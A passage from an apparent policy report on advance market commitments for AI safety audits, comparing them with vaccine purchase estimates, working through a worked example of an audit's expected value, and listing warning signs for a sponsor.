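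The Center for Global Development reports that the Market Shaping Accelerator has made such estimates for several products. The group expects benefits of more than 100 times the cost from offering $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion for the universal vaccine, more than 1,000 times from about $3.5 billion for drugs that work against many viruses, and more than 12 times from $700 million for a vaccine that reduces methane from livestock. For some health products, it instead estimates the cost of a year of healthy life, such as $39 for a test that diagnoses severe infections in newborns. It warns that the returns are not comparable, because the studies value different things over different periods and populations.

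None of the group's estimates is for an AI safety product. A reliable estimate for the audits is hard to produce because their value depends heavily on the assumed chance of harm. Suppose 2% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and the new audit finds 15 percentage points more of these flaws than the best free method. Each audit then finds 0.003 extra flaws on average. If an undetected flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, finding and fixing it is worth $100 million. The audit is then worth $0.3 million, less than it costs to carry out. If the chance of harm is 10%, the audit is worth $3 million, which justifies the price of $2.23 million.

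Nobody has the data to choose between 1% and 10%. Researchers also don't know how common such flaws are, how often developers would fix them, or how bad the worst accident could be. A broad antiviral would still be an excellent purchase even if its estimated benefit were ten times too high, but the same error would make the audits a waste of money. The case for paying vaccine makers generously therefore doesn't yet apply to AI audits.

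Grants and prepurchases are cheaper than a small AMC for a sponsor that wants to improve its estimate of how many serious flaws an audit would catch. A supplier that has to recover the same development cost from 20 audits needs $17.8 million for each, or $356 million in all, so starting with a smaller order would save little.

### Warning signs

Four signs suggest that the sponsor has the wrong terms or the wrong product:

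- No company registers. The price may be too low, but the sponsor should ask companies what is stopping them before raising it. More money will not help if developers refuse access to their models or if everyone is waiting for research to get cheaper.
- Only one company registers. The specification may favour its method, in which case the sponsor should rewrite it before anyone invests. If no other company could do the work, the sponsor should negotiate an ordinary contract and ask for evidence of costs.
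- A product qualifies almost immediately. GSK's pneumococcal vaccine passed a month after the company signed its contract, which was acceptable because the sponsors mainly wanted more doses. If the sponsor wanted an invention, it is paying for a development risk that nobody took.
- Developers buy the product but don't use it. They may want an audit certificate more than the findings. The sponsor should check what each developer changed after its audits, and stop buying more if the answer is usually nothing.
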